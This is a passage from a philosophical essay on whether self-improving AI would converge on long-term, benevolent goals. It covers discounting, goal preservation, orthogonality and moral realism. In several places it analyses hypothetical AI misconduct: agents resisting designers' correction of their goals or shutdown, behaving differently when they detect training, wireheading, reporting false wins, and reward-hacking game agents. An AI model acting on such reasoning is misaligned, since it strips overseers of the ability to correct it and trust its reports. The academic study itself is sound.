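Waiting starts to pay only when the civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has used up all the differences within that matter. It then has a store of matter at one temperature and a colder sky. If the matter is *r* times as hot as the sky, the number of bits it can erase by letting the matter cool is proportional to

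r − 1 − ln r

This is 0.31 when *r* is 2 and 992 when *r* is 1,000, so a civilization that waited for the larger gap could erase over 3,000 times as many bits at that stage.

The rebuttal is convincing about the present universe, though Bennett and colleagues admit that their model of the far future is crude. It still leaves some reason to compute slowly. They point out that each step of a computation creates less friction when it takes longer, but errors accumulate with time. A civilization short of negentropy should therefore compute at a moderate speed that balances friction against errors, just as a leaky circuit has a best speed, but it has no reason to sleep first.

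Both sides of this dispute expect a patient civilization to acquire matter. Under the aestivation hypothesis, it expands before it sleeps to gather materials for later. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the falling temperature adds to the normal incentive to take control of matter, even cold, inert matter, because a civilization could use it to build containers that capture some of the radiation and provide new places to put entropy. Omohundro drew a similar conclusion about machines in the 2007 talk, where he predicted that a chess program would want to build a spaceship, especially if its time horizon was very long.

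A sleeping civilization would also have to guard the resources it had gathered. Sandberg and colleagues expect it to leave automatic systems running to stop invaders and younger civilizations from using them up. These systems might, for instance, keep anyone else from launching self-copying probes. The simplest way to prevent trouble from younger civilizations would be to stop them from arising, although human existence shows that nobody has done this here.

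The guards might interfere with nature too. Very large stars collapse into black holes, which lock away matter that the civilization could have used for building, so the guards might seed gas clouds with dust to stop such stars from forming. Ordinary stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light over their lifetimes, and Sandberg and colleagues calculate that this loss is too small to make putting the stars out worthwhile.

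## Would a self-improving system give up its short-term goals?

A civilization would sleep for billions of years only if it cared about what happened after it woke up. The third of the four claims is that self-improving systems take a long view, so supporters of the convergence hypothesis need a reason to think a short-sighted system would become less so as it improved. One possible reason is that a system able to rewrite itself could also change how much it cares about the future.

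### Two ways to discount

Discounting means giving an outcome less weight the further in the future it lies. With exponential discounting, the weight falls by the same proportion at every step, so an outcome *t* steps away has a weight of

γ^t

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 per day, a reward tomorrow counts 90% as much as the same reward today, and a reward the day after counts 81% as much. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, mention one justification for this pattern. An agent that has a 10% chance of dying each day, and doesn't care what happens after its death, should use exactly these weights.

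With hyperbolic discounting, the weight falls quickly at first and then slowly. A simple version is

1/(1 + t)

Here a reward tomorrow counts half as much as one today, but a reward in 101 days counts 99% as much as one in 100 days.

Suppose an agent with these hyperbolic weights can have either 100 units of some resource on day 10 or 150 units on day 12. On day 0, the larger amount is worth 150/13, or 11.5, and the smaller is worth 100/11, or 9.1, so the agent plans to wait. On day 10, the larger amount is worth 150/3, or 50, and the smaller is worth 100, so the agent takes the 100. The offer hasn't changed and the agent has learned nothing, but its preference switched after day 7, when both options were worth 25.

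People often do the same. Lattimore and Hutter cite research in which many people preferred $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but preferred $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

The economist Strotz (1955) showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that if the weight of an outcome depends on how far away in time it is, people will in general stick to their plans only if they discount exponentially, that is, at a constant rate. An exponential discounter prefers the 150 units on both day 0 and day 10 if γ² is more than ⅔, which means γ is above about 0.82.

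### What self-modification would repair

An agent that can foresee changing its mind has a reason to prevent it. Strotz called this precommitment, and began his paper with the lines in which Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up. Strotz also chose to receive his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, even though this meant giving up some interest.

An agent that can edit its own code could bind itself more reliably than Odysseus did. On day 0, the hyperbolic agent would want to stop its later self from taking the 100 units. It would give up as much as 31 of the 150 units for a reliable way to do this, because the remaining 119 units would still have a slightly higher discounted value (119/13 ≈ 9.15) than the 100 units (100/11 ≈ 9.09).

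On that same day, though, it would take 100 units immediately over 150 in two days, because it values the later reward at only 50. The system uses its present preferences to decide what to change about itself, so it would remove the inconsistency but has no reason to remove this impatience.

But the impatience may fade later. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment only if it always gives future dates the same relative weights that it gave them at the start. The day-0 agent would therefore want its later self to keep weighting day 10 at 1/11 and day 12 at 1/13, even when day 10 arrives. If it succeeded, then on day 1,000 it would wait two days for a gain of just over 0.2%, because the weights for days 1,000 and 1,002 are 1/1,001 and 1/1,003.

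Something similar could happen to an agent with more than one goal. Suppose that on day 0 an agent gives 99% of its weight to a short-term goal, which it discounts by a factor of 0.9 per day, and 1% to a long-term goal, which it discounts by a factor of 0.999. If it never modifies itself, it starts every day with 99% of its weight on the short-term goal. If it modifies itself to keep valuing each future date as it did on day 0, the long-term goal has more than half the weight by day 45 and 99.7% by day 100. This happens because on day 0 the agent hardly cares whether the short-term goal is met after a few months.

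This supports the hypothesis more than anything in Gawdat's argument does. If a system could bind its future choices, even a slight concern for the long run could eventually dominate its behavior. But the system would patiently pursue whatever long-term goal it had, which could be making paperclips.

Other agents would stay short-sighted. An exponential discounter's preferences are already consistent over time, so it has no inconsistency to fix. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent is also consistent if it cares equally about everything up to a fixed date and about nothing afterwards. A trading system that cared only about profits until Friday could redesign itself many times without starting to care about later profits.

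Fixing an inconsistency could even make an agent more short-sighted. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that always considers only the present step and the next one. It can collect a single reward, which is worth ½ at the first step, ⅔ at the second, ¾ at the third, and so on. At the first step it decides to wait for the ⅔. At the second it decides to wait for the ¾, and it keeps waiting forever without collecting anything. A consistent agent that discounts exponentially with a γ of 0.9 would take the ¾ at the third step.

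If the two-step agent could bind itself at the start, it would collect ⅔ at the second step. But if it did this by fixing its present weights, it would care about nothing from the third step onwards, instead of continuing to look two steps ahead for as long as it ran.

Inconsistency does lower performance in practice. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) reports an experiment with hyperbolically discounting agents on 50 Atari games. A version that allowed for its changing preferences, and so kept to its plans, scored higher than an inconsistent one in 33 of the games. But Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent whose weights shift only slightly over time loses little by being inconsistent, so it would have little to gain from changing. They also think serious inconsistency is rare among game-playing programs.

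### Which savings are worth making?

Patience also determines which efficiency improvements an agent should make. Suppose an improvement takes 50 units of a resource to develop and then saves one unit at every step, starting immediately. For an exponential discounter, the savings are worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

which gives:

| Discount factor | Steps until a reward counts half | Value of the savings | Net gain |
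|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 | −40 |
| 0.98 | 34 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 950 |

The agent should make the improvement if its discount factor is 0.99, but at 0.9 it should go on wasting a unit at every step for as long as it runs, however intelligent it is. Bostrom accordingly lists a very high discount rate as one reason a superintelligence without rivals might not develop a technology. So the claim that self-improving systems become efficient depends partly on whether they give enough weight to the future.

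Self-improvement is an investment of this kind. Suppose building a successor takes half of a system's output for 20 steps, and the successor produces twice as much as the original from then on. A system with a discount factor of 0.99 gives up the equivalent of about 9 steps of normal output and gains about 82. At 0.9, it gives up 4.4 and gains only 1.2, so it wouldn't build the successor.

If AI systems decided for themselves whether to self-improve, those that chose to would tend to be patient already. Patience and self-improvement would then be correlated even if improvement never made any system more patient. But today companies pay for the improvements and decide which systems get them, so a system with very short-term goals can still become more capable.

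Impatience doesn't guarantee modest consumption either. Bostrom explains that an agent that discounts the future exponentially may keep expanding through space, even though the speed of light prevents its resources from growing exponentially forever. The agent gives little weight today to the resources that a probe launched in 100 million years would gather, but it gives equally little weight to the resources needed to launch it. If launching a probe is worthwhile now, launching a similar one later can be worthwhile too.

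### Why keep the same goals?

A system with a discount factor of 0.9 might be able to raise it to 0.99 by editing one line of code, but it would use 0.9 to judge the change. By that standard, its more patient successor would spend 50 units on savings worth only 10. A patient system would have an equally good reason not to become impatient.

The question is one of goal preservation, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. Omohundro calls the utility function the most precious part of a system. In his example, a chess robot resists when someone tries to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the same goals is in a sense more basic than survival. A program that expects a copy with the same goals to carry on its work has little reason to resist deletion.

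*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* explains that an entity would never choose to alter its utility function if it cared only about maximizing that function and could predict which actions would alter it. Many real systems fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved which designs lead an agent to keep its goals. They imagine a program that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function. The replacement gives every situation the highest possible score, 1. They compare three designs:

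- A hedonistic agent judges each future situation by the utility function it will have at that time.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that it will keep behaving as it does now whatever it changes.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account how the change would affect its behavior.

Suppose the program now scores an average of 0.6 per game, has a discount factor of 0.9 per game, and would lose every game after the replacement because it would no longer have any reason to try. The designs value the two options as follows:

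| Design | Keep the present goal | Replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might replace its goal or damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal, and Everitt and colleagues prove that any changes it makes to itself will be harmless as judged by its original utility function. They acknowledge that such an agent does well by that standard almost by definition, because it maximizes that function. The theorem is still useful because it shows that goal preservation depends on how an agent evaluates the future, not on intelligence alone. It doesn't rule out a realistic agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports false wins.

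The hedonistic agent gives up all its goals, including its short-term ones. Everitt and colleagues think that in the worst case it would then care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, and people might find the agent hard to stop. In a milder case, it wouldn't care whether anyone shut it down. It wouldn't care about the flourishing of others in either case.

The realistic agent also has drawbacks, because it will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function. If they planned to let it learn gradually what people value, it will have a reason to stop learning and keep the values it started with. If developers gave such a system a simple short-term goal, hoping to broaden it later, the system might prevent them from doing so.

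### Bargains, threats and small print

A self-improving system would usually preserve its goals, but changing a goal is sometimes the best way to achieve it. Omohundro gives the examples of a system short of money that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, a defeated military system that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction, and a criminal system that agrees to value obeying the law to stay out of prison.

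Suppose the chess robot would win 1,000 games if left alone, but there is a 90% chance that people will shut it down unless it agrees to care about checkers too. If it refuses, it can expect to win 100 games of chess. If it agrees, it will spend half its time on checkers and win 500 games of chess. It should agree, because doing so serves its existing goal of winning at chess.

Bostrom adds that an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they trust it enough to make deals. It might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. That would lead it towards caring about others, but only because it already wanted to care about them.

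Another of Bostrom's exceptions counts against the hypothesis. Storing and applying a complicated utility function takes resources, so an agent may delete a part that is unlikely to affect its decisions. Suppose one clause protects a rare orchid. The clause has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever changing a decision, and the agent will gain 1,000 units of utility if it does, so its expected value is one unit. If storing and checking the clause uses resources worth five units, the agent should delete it. An efficient system could therefore lose its concern for rare things just to save resources.

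Bargains could also make short-term goals disappear. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 per day gives all the days from day 100 onwards combined less than a thousandth of today's weight. It should therefore be willing to let someone else choose its goals from day 100 in return for almost any benefit now. *The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that if a goal requires an agent to keep operating for some time, a shutdown before the goal's horizon necessarily makes it harder to achieve. A shutdown or a change of goals after the horizon needn't matter to the agent.

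So short-term goals are easy to replace if the buyer is willing to wait until they expire. The new goals depend on the buyer. A conservation charity could pay the agent to protect forests from day 100, but a paperclip company might offer it more to make paperclips.

### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

In these exceptions, the agent's present goals give it a reason to change. The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality would allow an agent to drop a goal even without such a reason. Their July 2025 paper, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, distinguishes means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Omohundro and Bostrom rely on means-rationality because they want their conclusions to apply to agents with almost any goal. Southan and colleagues argue that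 abandoning a goal doesn't violate means-rationality, because the agent never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time.

In a simplified version of an example from Southan and colleagues, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose that goal by the second. She doesn't press it, so she paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer has the goal. If Southan and colleagues are right, she is never irrational.

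The obvious objection is that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she presses. Southan and colleagues reply that means-rationality allows her to set herself up to fail at a goal she will no longer have when she fails. A critic in an online discussion of the paper answered that irrationality consists in failing to take the necessary means to a goal, not in failing to achieve it, and that keeping the goal is one of the necessary means to a blue wall.

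The dispute is ultimately about what it means to have a goal. In the same discussion, Southan said of a similar case that the person fails by "the goal" but never by "her goal". If Marian wants the wall to be blue, a half-painted wall fails to meet that goal, whatever she wants on the second day. If she only wants to avoid having unfulfilled goals, she can either drop the goal or paint the wall.

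Southan and colleagues have a better case if rationality is only a matter of coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes what someone can coherently intend from what they have reason to do. Someone who intends to paint a wall but refuses to buy paint is incoherent. They can become coherent by buying paint or by giving up the intention, and coherence alone doesn't favor either.

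But an expected-utility maximizer, besides staying coherent, uses its present utility function to score all possible outcomes, including those in which it will have a different one. If Marian were such an agent, she would compare a blue wall with a half-painted one and press the button, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would. One commenter thought the timing problem was only a description of Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent. Southan disagreed, because the argument is only that agents wouldn't be irrational if they changed their goals, not that they will change them. Southan also accepted that keeping a goal is usually instrumentally rational, and that an AI might keep its goals for other reasons, such as having been built to resemble people.

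The timing problem therefore weakens the claim that every rational agent must preserve its goals more than it weakens the prediction that most capable AI systems will do so. The prediction depends on whether developers build systems that judge the future by their present goals. Such systems are good at long projects, so developers have a reason to build them.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues, in discussing self-preservation, that something that helps with one of an agent's goals may not help with its goals as a whole. This also applies to short-term goals. In an online discussion titled *to what degree do we have goals*, a commenter imagined wanting peace on earth and would refuse to press a button that removed the desire, but would press one that removed a desire for heroin and consider the problem solved. An agent with a mixture of goals might well remove its cravings, since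 they are often short-term and get in the way of other goals, but an agent with only cravings would have no reason to.

Even if the argument from the timing problem succeeds completely, it shows only that goals may change. Marian could wake up on the second day wanting a red wall, no wall or a thriving forest. Supporters of the convergence hypothesis would still need a reason to expect that Marian would want the forest.

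### Goals that come from training

A language model's goals come from training rather than from a hand-written utility function. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that present methods shape a system's goals through imitation learning, in which the system learns from people's answers, and reinforcement learning, which trains it to maximize expected discounted rewards. The training algorithm adjusts the system whether or not the change serves the system's present goals. Goal preservation affects the result only if the system can influence its own training, for example by behaving differently when it detects that it is being trained.

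This gives developers a good deal of control over how far ahead a system looks. Lattimore and Hutter note that discounting lets whoever controls an agent explicitly adjust how short-sighted it is. Developers may choose a longer horizon simply because it improves performance. In the Atari experiments in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, the consistent hyperbolic agent beat a standard exponential one in 40 of the 50 games, with a median improvement of 51.3%. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because only the hyperbolic agent received the current time step as an input. But it suggests that developers could have reasons unrelated to flourishing for changing how a system discounts.

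A system's goals may also cover a different span of time than its training rewards. Suppose every training task lasts an hour and rewards stop when it ends. A system that cares only about that hour can earn the highest reward. So can a system that cares about the next century and does well on the tasks because it expects this to help later. Which kind of system training produces then depends on which goals are easier to learn.

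It isn't clear how firmly today's AI systems hold any goal. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) argues that language models treat each turn of a conversation as a new problem and rebuild their objectives from the latest prompt. This would make it easy for users to talk them out of their priorities. A participant in the discussion of the timing problem had the opposite impression, that to the extent current AI systems care about things, they care the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. Someone who cares in that way would refuse a change to their values that would make murder acceptable to them.

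AI already helps train its successors. AlphaEvolve, for example, sped up the training of Google's Gemini models. But people still decide what to train the new models for. If an AI chose the data and the rewards, it would be more like a self-modifying agent, because it could try to pass on its own goals. It might fail, as human developers can, because training is an unreliable way to give a system a particular goal.

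An AI that understood this might delay building a successor. The system with a discount factor of 0.99, for example, could double its output after 20 steps of work. If a successor with different goals would produce nothing the original system valued, the original should build a successor only if the chance of passing on its goals is at least 56%. A more cautious system might first spend time on better training methods.

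Even if every system tries to preserve its goals, small risks of failure also add up. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing on its goals, the original goals have only a 36% chance of surviving 20 generations. The new goals would depend on what the training happened to reward, and nothing about this process favors concern for other life.

Repeated self-improvement may, however, favor long-term goals over short-term ones. A system with a discount factor of 0.9 per day has almost no reason to prevent a fault in its successor's goals that would appear only after 100 days. A system that cared about the next thousand years would have a strong reason to look for such faults. Long-term goals would therefore probably survive better than short-term ones over many generations, whether they were about forests or paperclips.

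## Does reason or morality require caring about the long run and about others?

A system that plans a thousand years ahead can still have no goal except making paperclips. But supporters of the convergence hypothesis also have an argument that doesn't depend on what serves the system's present goals. They can argue that some goals are mistaken, as a sum can be, and that a good enough mind would notice. Gawdat relies on this idea when he predicts that an AI ordered to kill most of humanity would see that it had "the wrong objective".

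### Is it a mistake to care less about later?

The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought so. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he argued that a feeling next year should matter as much to a person as a feeling in the next minute, if both are equally certain. Philosophers call this view temporal neutrality. *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* points out that John Rawls accepted it, though he disagreed with Sidgwick about many other things. In 1928 the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey applied it to whole societies in a paper on how much a nation should save. He refused to discount later enjoyments because he thought this was indefensible and came from a weak imagination.

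Neutrality amounts to a discount factor of exactly 1. If the future has no end, one unit of enjoyment a day forever and two units a day forever both add up to infinity, so their totals can't show which is better. Ramsey solved this by assuming a best attainable level of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and adding up how far a society falls short of it. If the shortfall is 8 units this year and halves every year, the total is 16, and a plan with a total shortfall of 12 is better.

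Meghan Sullivan's recent book *Time Biases* defends neutrality. Timmerman (2020), in *Review of Time Biases*, sets out its two main arguments against near bias, the preference for having good things soon and bad things late. Many people, for example, would rather have a three-hour colonoscopy in eighteen months than a two-hour one today. Sullivan argues that a rational person wants their life from now on to go as well as possible, and that it would go better with the shorter procedure. She also argues that rational preferences ignore arbitrary differences, such as distance from the present.

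The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume would have rejected both arguments. He held that we can use reason to learn what is true and which means lead to which ends, but not to rank the ends. In his view, a preference is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or involves choosing means that won't work. Someone who knowingly prefers a smaller good to a larger one makes neither mistake, nor does the patient who knows that the later colonoscopy will take longer.

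Sullivan's argument about a life going well has little force for a machine that doesn't care how its life goes. The argument about arbitrariness applies more widely, but it may rule out too much. A preference for paperclips over staples is arbitrary too, and a system that dropped every arbitrary preference might have nothing left to pursue. Defenders of neutrality can answer that the date doesn't change the thing the agent wants, since a clip made next year holds paper just as well. According to *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, these defenders think a near-biased person ends up with less pleasure by that person's own standards. This is convincing if the person wants as much pleasure as possible and has merely been impatient, but a late clip is worth less to an agent that wants clips *soon*.

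The charge of arbitrariness also applies to the past. In *Against Time Bias* (2015), Greene and Sullivan argue that anyone who rejects near bias should be neutral between past and future as well. But most people, if they woke up in hospital, would rather learn that they had already been through ten hours of agonizing surgery than that they still faced one hour of it.

Sullivan argues against this attitude with an example. Suppose someone who cares nothing for past pleasures can have two cookies at three o'clock or one at five. If they choose the two, then at four o'clock they will wish they had chosen the one, because that pleasure would still be ahead of them. If it is always permissible to choose an option one will never regret over an option one will regret, they may choose one cookie over two, which seems absurd. Timmerman suspects that the rule about regret is at fault, because it would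 also let someone choose 5 units of good with no pain over 11 units that came with one unit of pain and a moment's regret during the pain.

Some patterns of concern look irrational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain normally, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, although he minds it as much as anyone once Tuesday comes. Bostrom replies that this man may be irrational in some sense but could still be highly intelligent, because he could excel at predicting and planning. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, uses Sharon Street's version of the case to question this reply. In it, Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anesthetic. She knows she will be horrified on the day and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there.

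Hortense doesn't care in advance about pain on Tuesdays but minds it when Tuesday arrives, so she wastes resources working against herself, as an agent with hyperbolic discounting does. She could end this conflict either by caring about Tuesdays in advance or by no longer minding pain on Tuesdays. Coherence doesn't require one solution rather than the other, and an impatient agent that discounts exponentially is already coherent.

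Neutrality could also be harsh on people now alive. Suppose a plan would halve everyone's well-being for a century and then raise it to 1% above normal for 20,000 years. The plan loses the equivalent of 50 years of normal well-being and gains 200, so a neutral planner should adopt it. A planner with a discount factor of 0.99 per year would value the loss at about 32 years and the gain at less than 0.4, and so would reject the plan.

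### From later selves to other people

Temporal neutrality extends an agent's concern to its whole future, but not to anyone else. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and time*, the second part of *Reasons and Persons*, argues that this combination is unstable. He argues against the self-interest theory, the view that each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for themselves over their whole life.

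Suppose Ann can have 10 units of pleasure today, have 15 next year, or give a stranger 20. On the self-interest theory, she should take the 15, because favoring today would be arbitrary. A moralist can then ask why favoring Ann isn't just as arbitrary, and recommend the 20. If Ann answers that the stranger's pleasure isn't hers, someone who lives for the moment can likewise answer that next year's pleasure isn't happening now. Any argument for choosing the 15 over the 10 therefore seems to support the 20 as well, unless Ann limits it in a way that would also let her choose the 10.

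So the instability can end in either impartial morality or the present-aim theory, which says that people have most reason to do what serves their present aims. *Parfit's P* quotes Parfit's conclusion that we should reject the self-interest theory and accept a "critical" version of the present-aim theory. This version allows that some aims are irrational in themselves, so it leaves open whether making endless paperclips is one of them.

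One defense of the self-interest theory is Sidgwick's view that the distinction between one individual and another is real and fundamental. If Ann waits for the 15, she will be there to enjoy it, but nobody will repay her for the 20. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, doesn't find the theory plausible. But he doubts that its supporters owe Parfit an argument for treating persons and times differently, because Parfit gives no argument for caring about pain and not about the smell of eucalyptus.

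Others question whether the bond with one's later self is strong enough to justify caring about that self. Sullivan (2014), in *Featured Philosop-her*, considers the view that what matters is how closely two people resemble and continue each other. On this view, the "Jetski-Granny-Meghan" of 2048 seems to deserve less of Sullivan's concern than the Meghan of tomorrow. Sullivan rejects the view because she thinks that persisting as the same person is not a matter of degree.

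Parfit's argument could matter for an AI that cared about its own welfare, especially if it could copy itself and had no clear answer to which copy was "it". But a paperclip maker isn't selfish, and would scrap itself for the metal if that raised the total number of clips. It is already impartial between itself and everyone else because it gives no weight to anyone's welfare, so it has no concern for itself that the argument could extend to others.

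### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is close to Hume's view but narrower. It is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* suggests that "efficiency" would be a better word. The thesis would then be that a system's efficiency puts almost no limit on its final goals.

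Bostrom cautions that a very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and that a system with an urgent desire to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. He also limits the thesis to what is possible, so it doesn't imply that developers could easily give a superintelligence any goal they liked.

*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) argues that these qualifications defeat a strict reading of the thesis, while accepting that goals could vary far more than people tend to imagine. That seems right, but it doesn't help the convergence hypothesis much, because none of the qualifications favors kindness. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects, more importantly, that people treat an argument that hostile AI is possible as though it showed that hostile AI is likely.

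The complaint matters here because the defensible form of the convergence hypothesis is about what *most* self-improving systems would come to value, so it could be true even if a superintelligent paperclip maker were possible. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives a useful picture of the options, which he credits to Stuart Armstrong. A system's goal is a point that may move through the space of possible goals as the system revises itself. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point could come to rest almost anywhere. If morality compels every intelligent mind, there is only one resting place. There could also be a handful of resting places, each attracting the goals that start near it. Developers would then have some margin for error but would still have to start the system near a good resting place.

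### Would a superintelligence think again about its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two different senses. To escape human control, a system would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and consider what matters. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to work out how to reach a given goal.

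Müller and Cannon use the example of a vastly improved program for the board game Go. People who fear AI imagine it realizing that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also realize that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think any line between these two kinds of thought is arbitrary.

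They also compare a foot soldier, who follows orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. But the general's goal is still to win the war, so this is only better instrumental reasoning. A better example is the adult they describe, who lets a child win at chess because the point is for both to enjoy the game. But that adult must already care whether the child has fun.

Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals. But a paperclip maker would judge an alternative goal, such as preserving ecosystems, by how many paperclips it would produce, so it would usually keep the goal it had. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't look beyond this narrow standard. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal all along would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

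That answer is partly circular, as Häggström admits, because it assumes that a mind can have a fixed final goal, and people often seem not to have one. But Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, suggests that people do have drives they don't revise, such as the drive to breathe. Dung also points out that AI developers can train a system to maximize almost any reward. Some game-playing programs have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game, and greater skill only makes them better at collecting points this way. Dung leaves open whether such training could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence, or whether those abilities would limit which rewards work.

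Häggström's earlier paper, *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), examines several other ways in which the standard picture might fail. One is that human motives are messy and may not divide neatly into final and instrumental goals. Another, from Tegmark, is that a goal can lose its meaning as a system learns more about the world. An AI built to get as many souls as possible into heaven would no longer have a meaningful goal if it concluded that there are no souls. Its intelligence would have undermined the goal without determining what it would want next. Häggström found the challenges "far from conclusive" but thought they called for some humility about predicting what AI will want.

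### From moral truth to good behavior

The paperclip maker lacked a standard that didn't depend on its own goal, and moral truth might supply one. Häggström breaks this route into three claims:

1. There are moral truths that hold whatever anyone wants (moral realism).
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
3. Knowing them moves an agent to act on them (moral internalism).

Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

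Skeptics about moral truth can use the Go program to attack the first claim. The statement that killing all humans has negative utility is false if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, and a clever program will reject it as it would any other factual error. If the term means more suffering than pleasure in the world, the program may accept the statement and still carry on, because its goal is to win at Go. Realists need a sense of "wrong" that doesn't depend on the program's goals and still gives it a reason to stop. Many philosophers think there is one, but if they are mistaken, a superintelligence can't discover it.

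Bostrom replies that a superb planner might lack some faculty needed to discover moral facts. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, offers a reason to doubt this. He suggests that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to moral considerations may develop together, partly on the grounds that psychopaths also have certain cognitive deficits. If so, developers might not be able to remove the moral sensitivity without damaging the other. This would support a tendency toward morality, and the hypothesis requires only a tendency. Dung answers that this is a tendency to *understand* morality, and that a system could give perfect answers about what it ought to do without caring.

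The remaining question is whether a superintelligence that knew right from wrong would be motivated to do right. Many internalists claim only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Strong internalism has no such exceptions, but Dung argues that even it doesn't guarantee that the machine would have any motive to do right. Strong internalists don't deny that a professor of ethics could write excellent papers and be completely unmoved by them. They say that such a professor isn't sincerely making moral judgments. By the same reasoning, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, they would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but describing the machine this way wouldn't change what it does.

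A supporter could drop the claim about words and instead predict that any mind that fully understood what suffering is like would want to prevent it. This prediction is more useful because it could be true of machines whatever "wrong" means. But Bostrom points out that an agent might have other desires strong enough to override such a motive. If a system valued preventing the suffering at 5 units and making paperclips at 1,000, it would want to prevent the suffering but would still make the paperclips if it had to choose.

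### What is a paperclip for?

Petersen's argument for ethical superintelligence starts from how hard it is to specify a goal, and it doesn't require moral truths. An order to maximize paperclips leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometers long, or clips that snap when used, and whether something is still a paperclip when there is no paper and nobody to use it. Programmers can't settle every such question beforehand, so the system would have to learn what its final goal is.

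This raises a difficulty that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the system has a standard for judging its final goal, that standard seems to be its real final goal. If it has no standard, any change is arbitrary, and it hasn't learned anything. Petersen's solution is coherence, where the system adjusts its beliefs and goals until they fit together and treats none as beyond revision. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, he seems to have found a better goal in this way, not just a different one.

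Software has no sharp line between later versions, copies and descendants of a system, so a system that made its plans coherent would cooperate with all of them. Petersen adds that it would also see itself as continuing its designers' project, and would interpret "paperclip" in light of why people want paperclips. Even if the designer were a mad scientist taking revenge on a former boss at an office supply store, the system would see that her goals, too, grew out of other people's. It would end up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks this plausibly *is* ethical reasoning.

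The first half of this is persuasive, because a system that has to find out what people meant by a word has good reason to ask what they wanted. But knowing where a goal came from doesn't oblige anyone to share its original purpose. For example, people use contraception even though they know that sexual desire evolved because it led to offspring.

Petersen mentions two other gaps. First, the philosopher Allan Gibbard has argued that a perfectly coherent Caligula could set out to maximize suffering. Second, a goal might be simple enough to specify exactly, such as making as many objects as possible of a certain alloy, shape and size, and the system would then have nothing to learn. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) again treats learning final goals as a problem to solve, alongside working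 out which values a given system has.

### Many values instead of one

More recently, Heylighen (2026) argued in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that no real intelligence could have a single ruling goal. The paper traces values to the mechanisms that keep organisms alive. Taste, for example, stands in for natural selection when it makes an animal spit out a bitter berry whose poison would have killed it. Organisms have many such mechanisms, which respond to different things over different spans of time, and nothing combines them into a single utility function.

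Heylighen thinks intelligence needs values because the world offers too many possibilities to examine. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game can go in roughly

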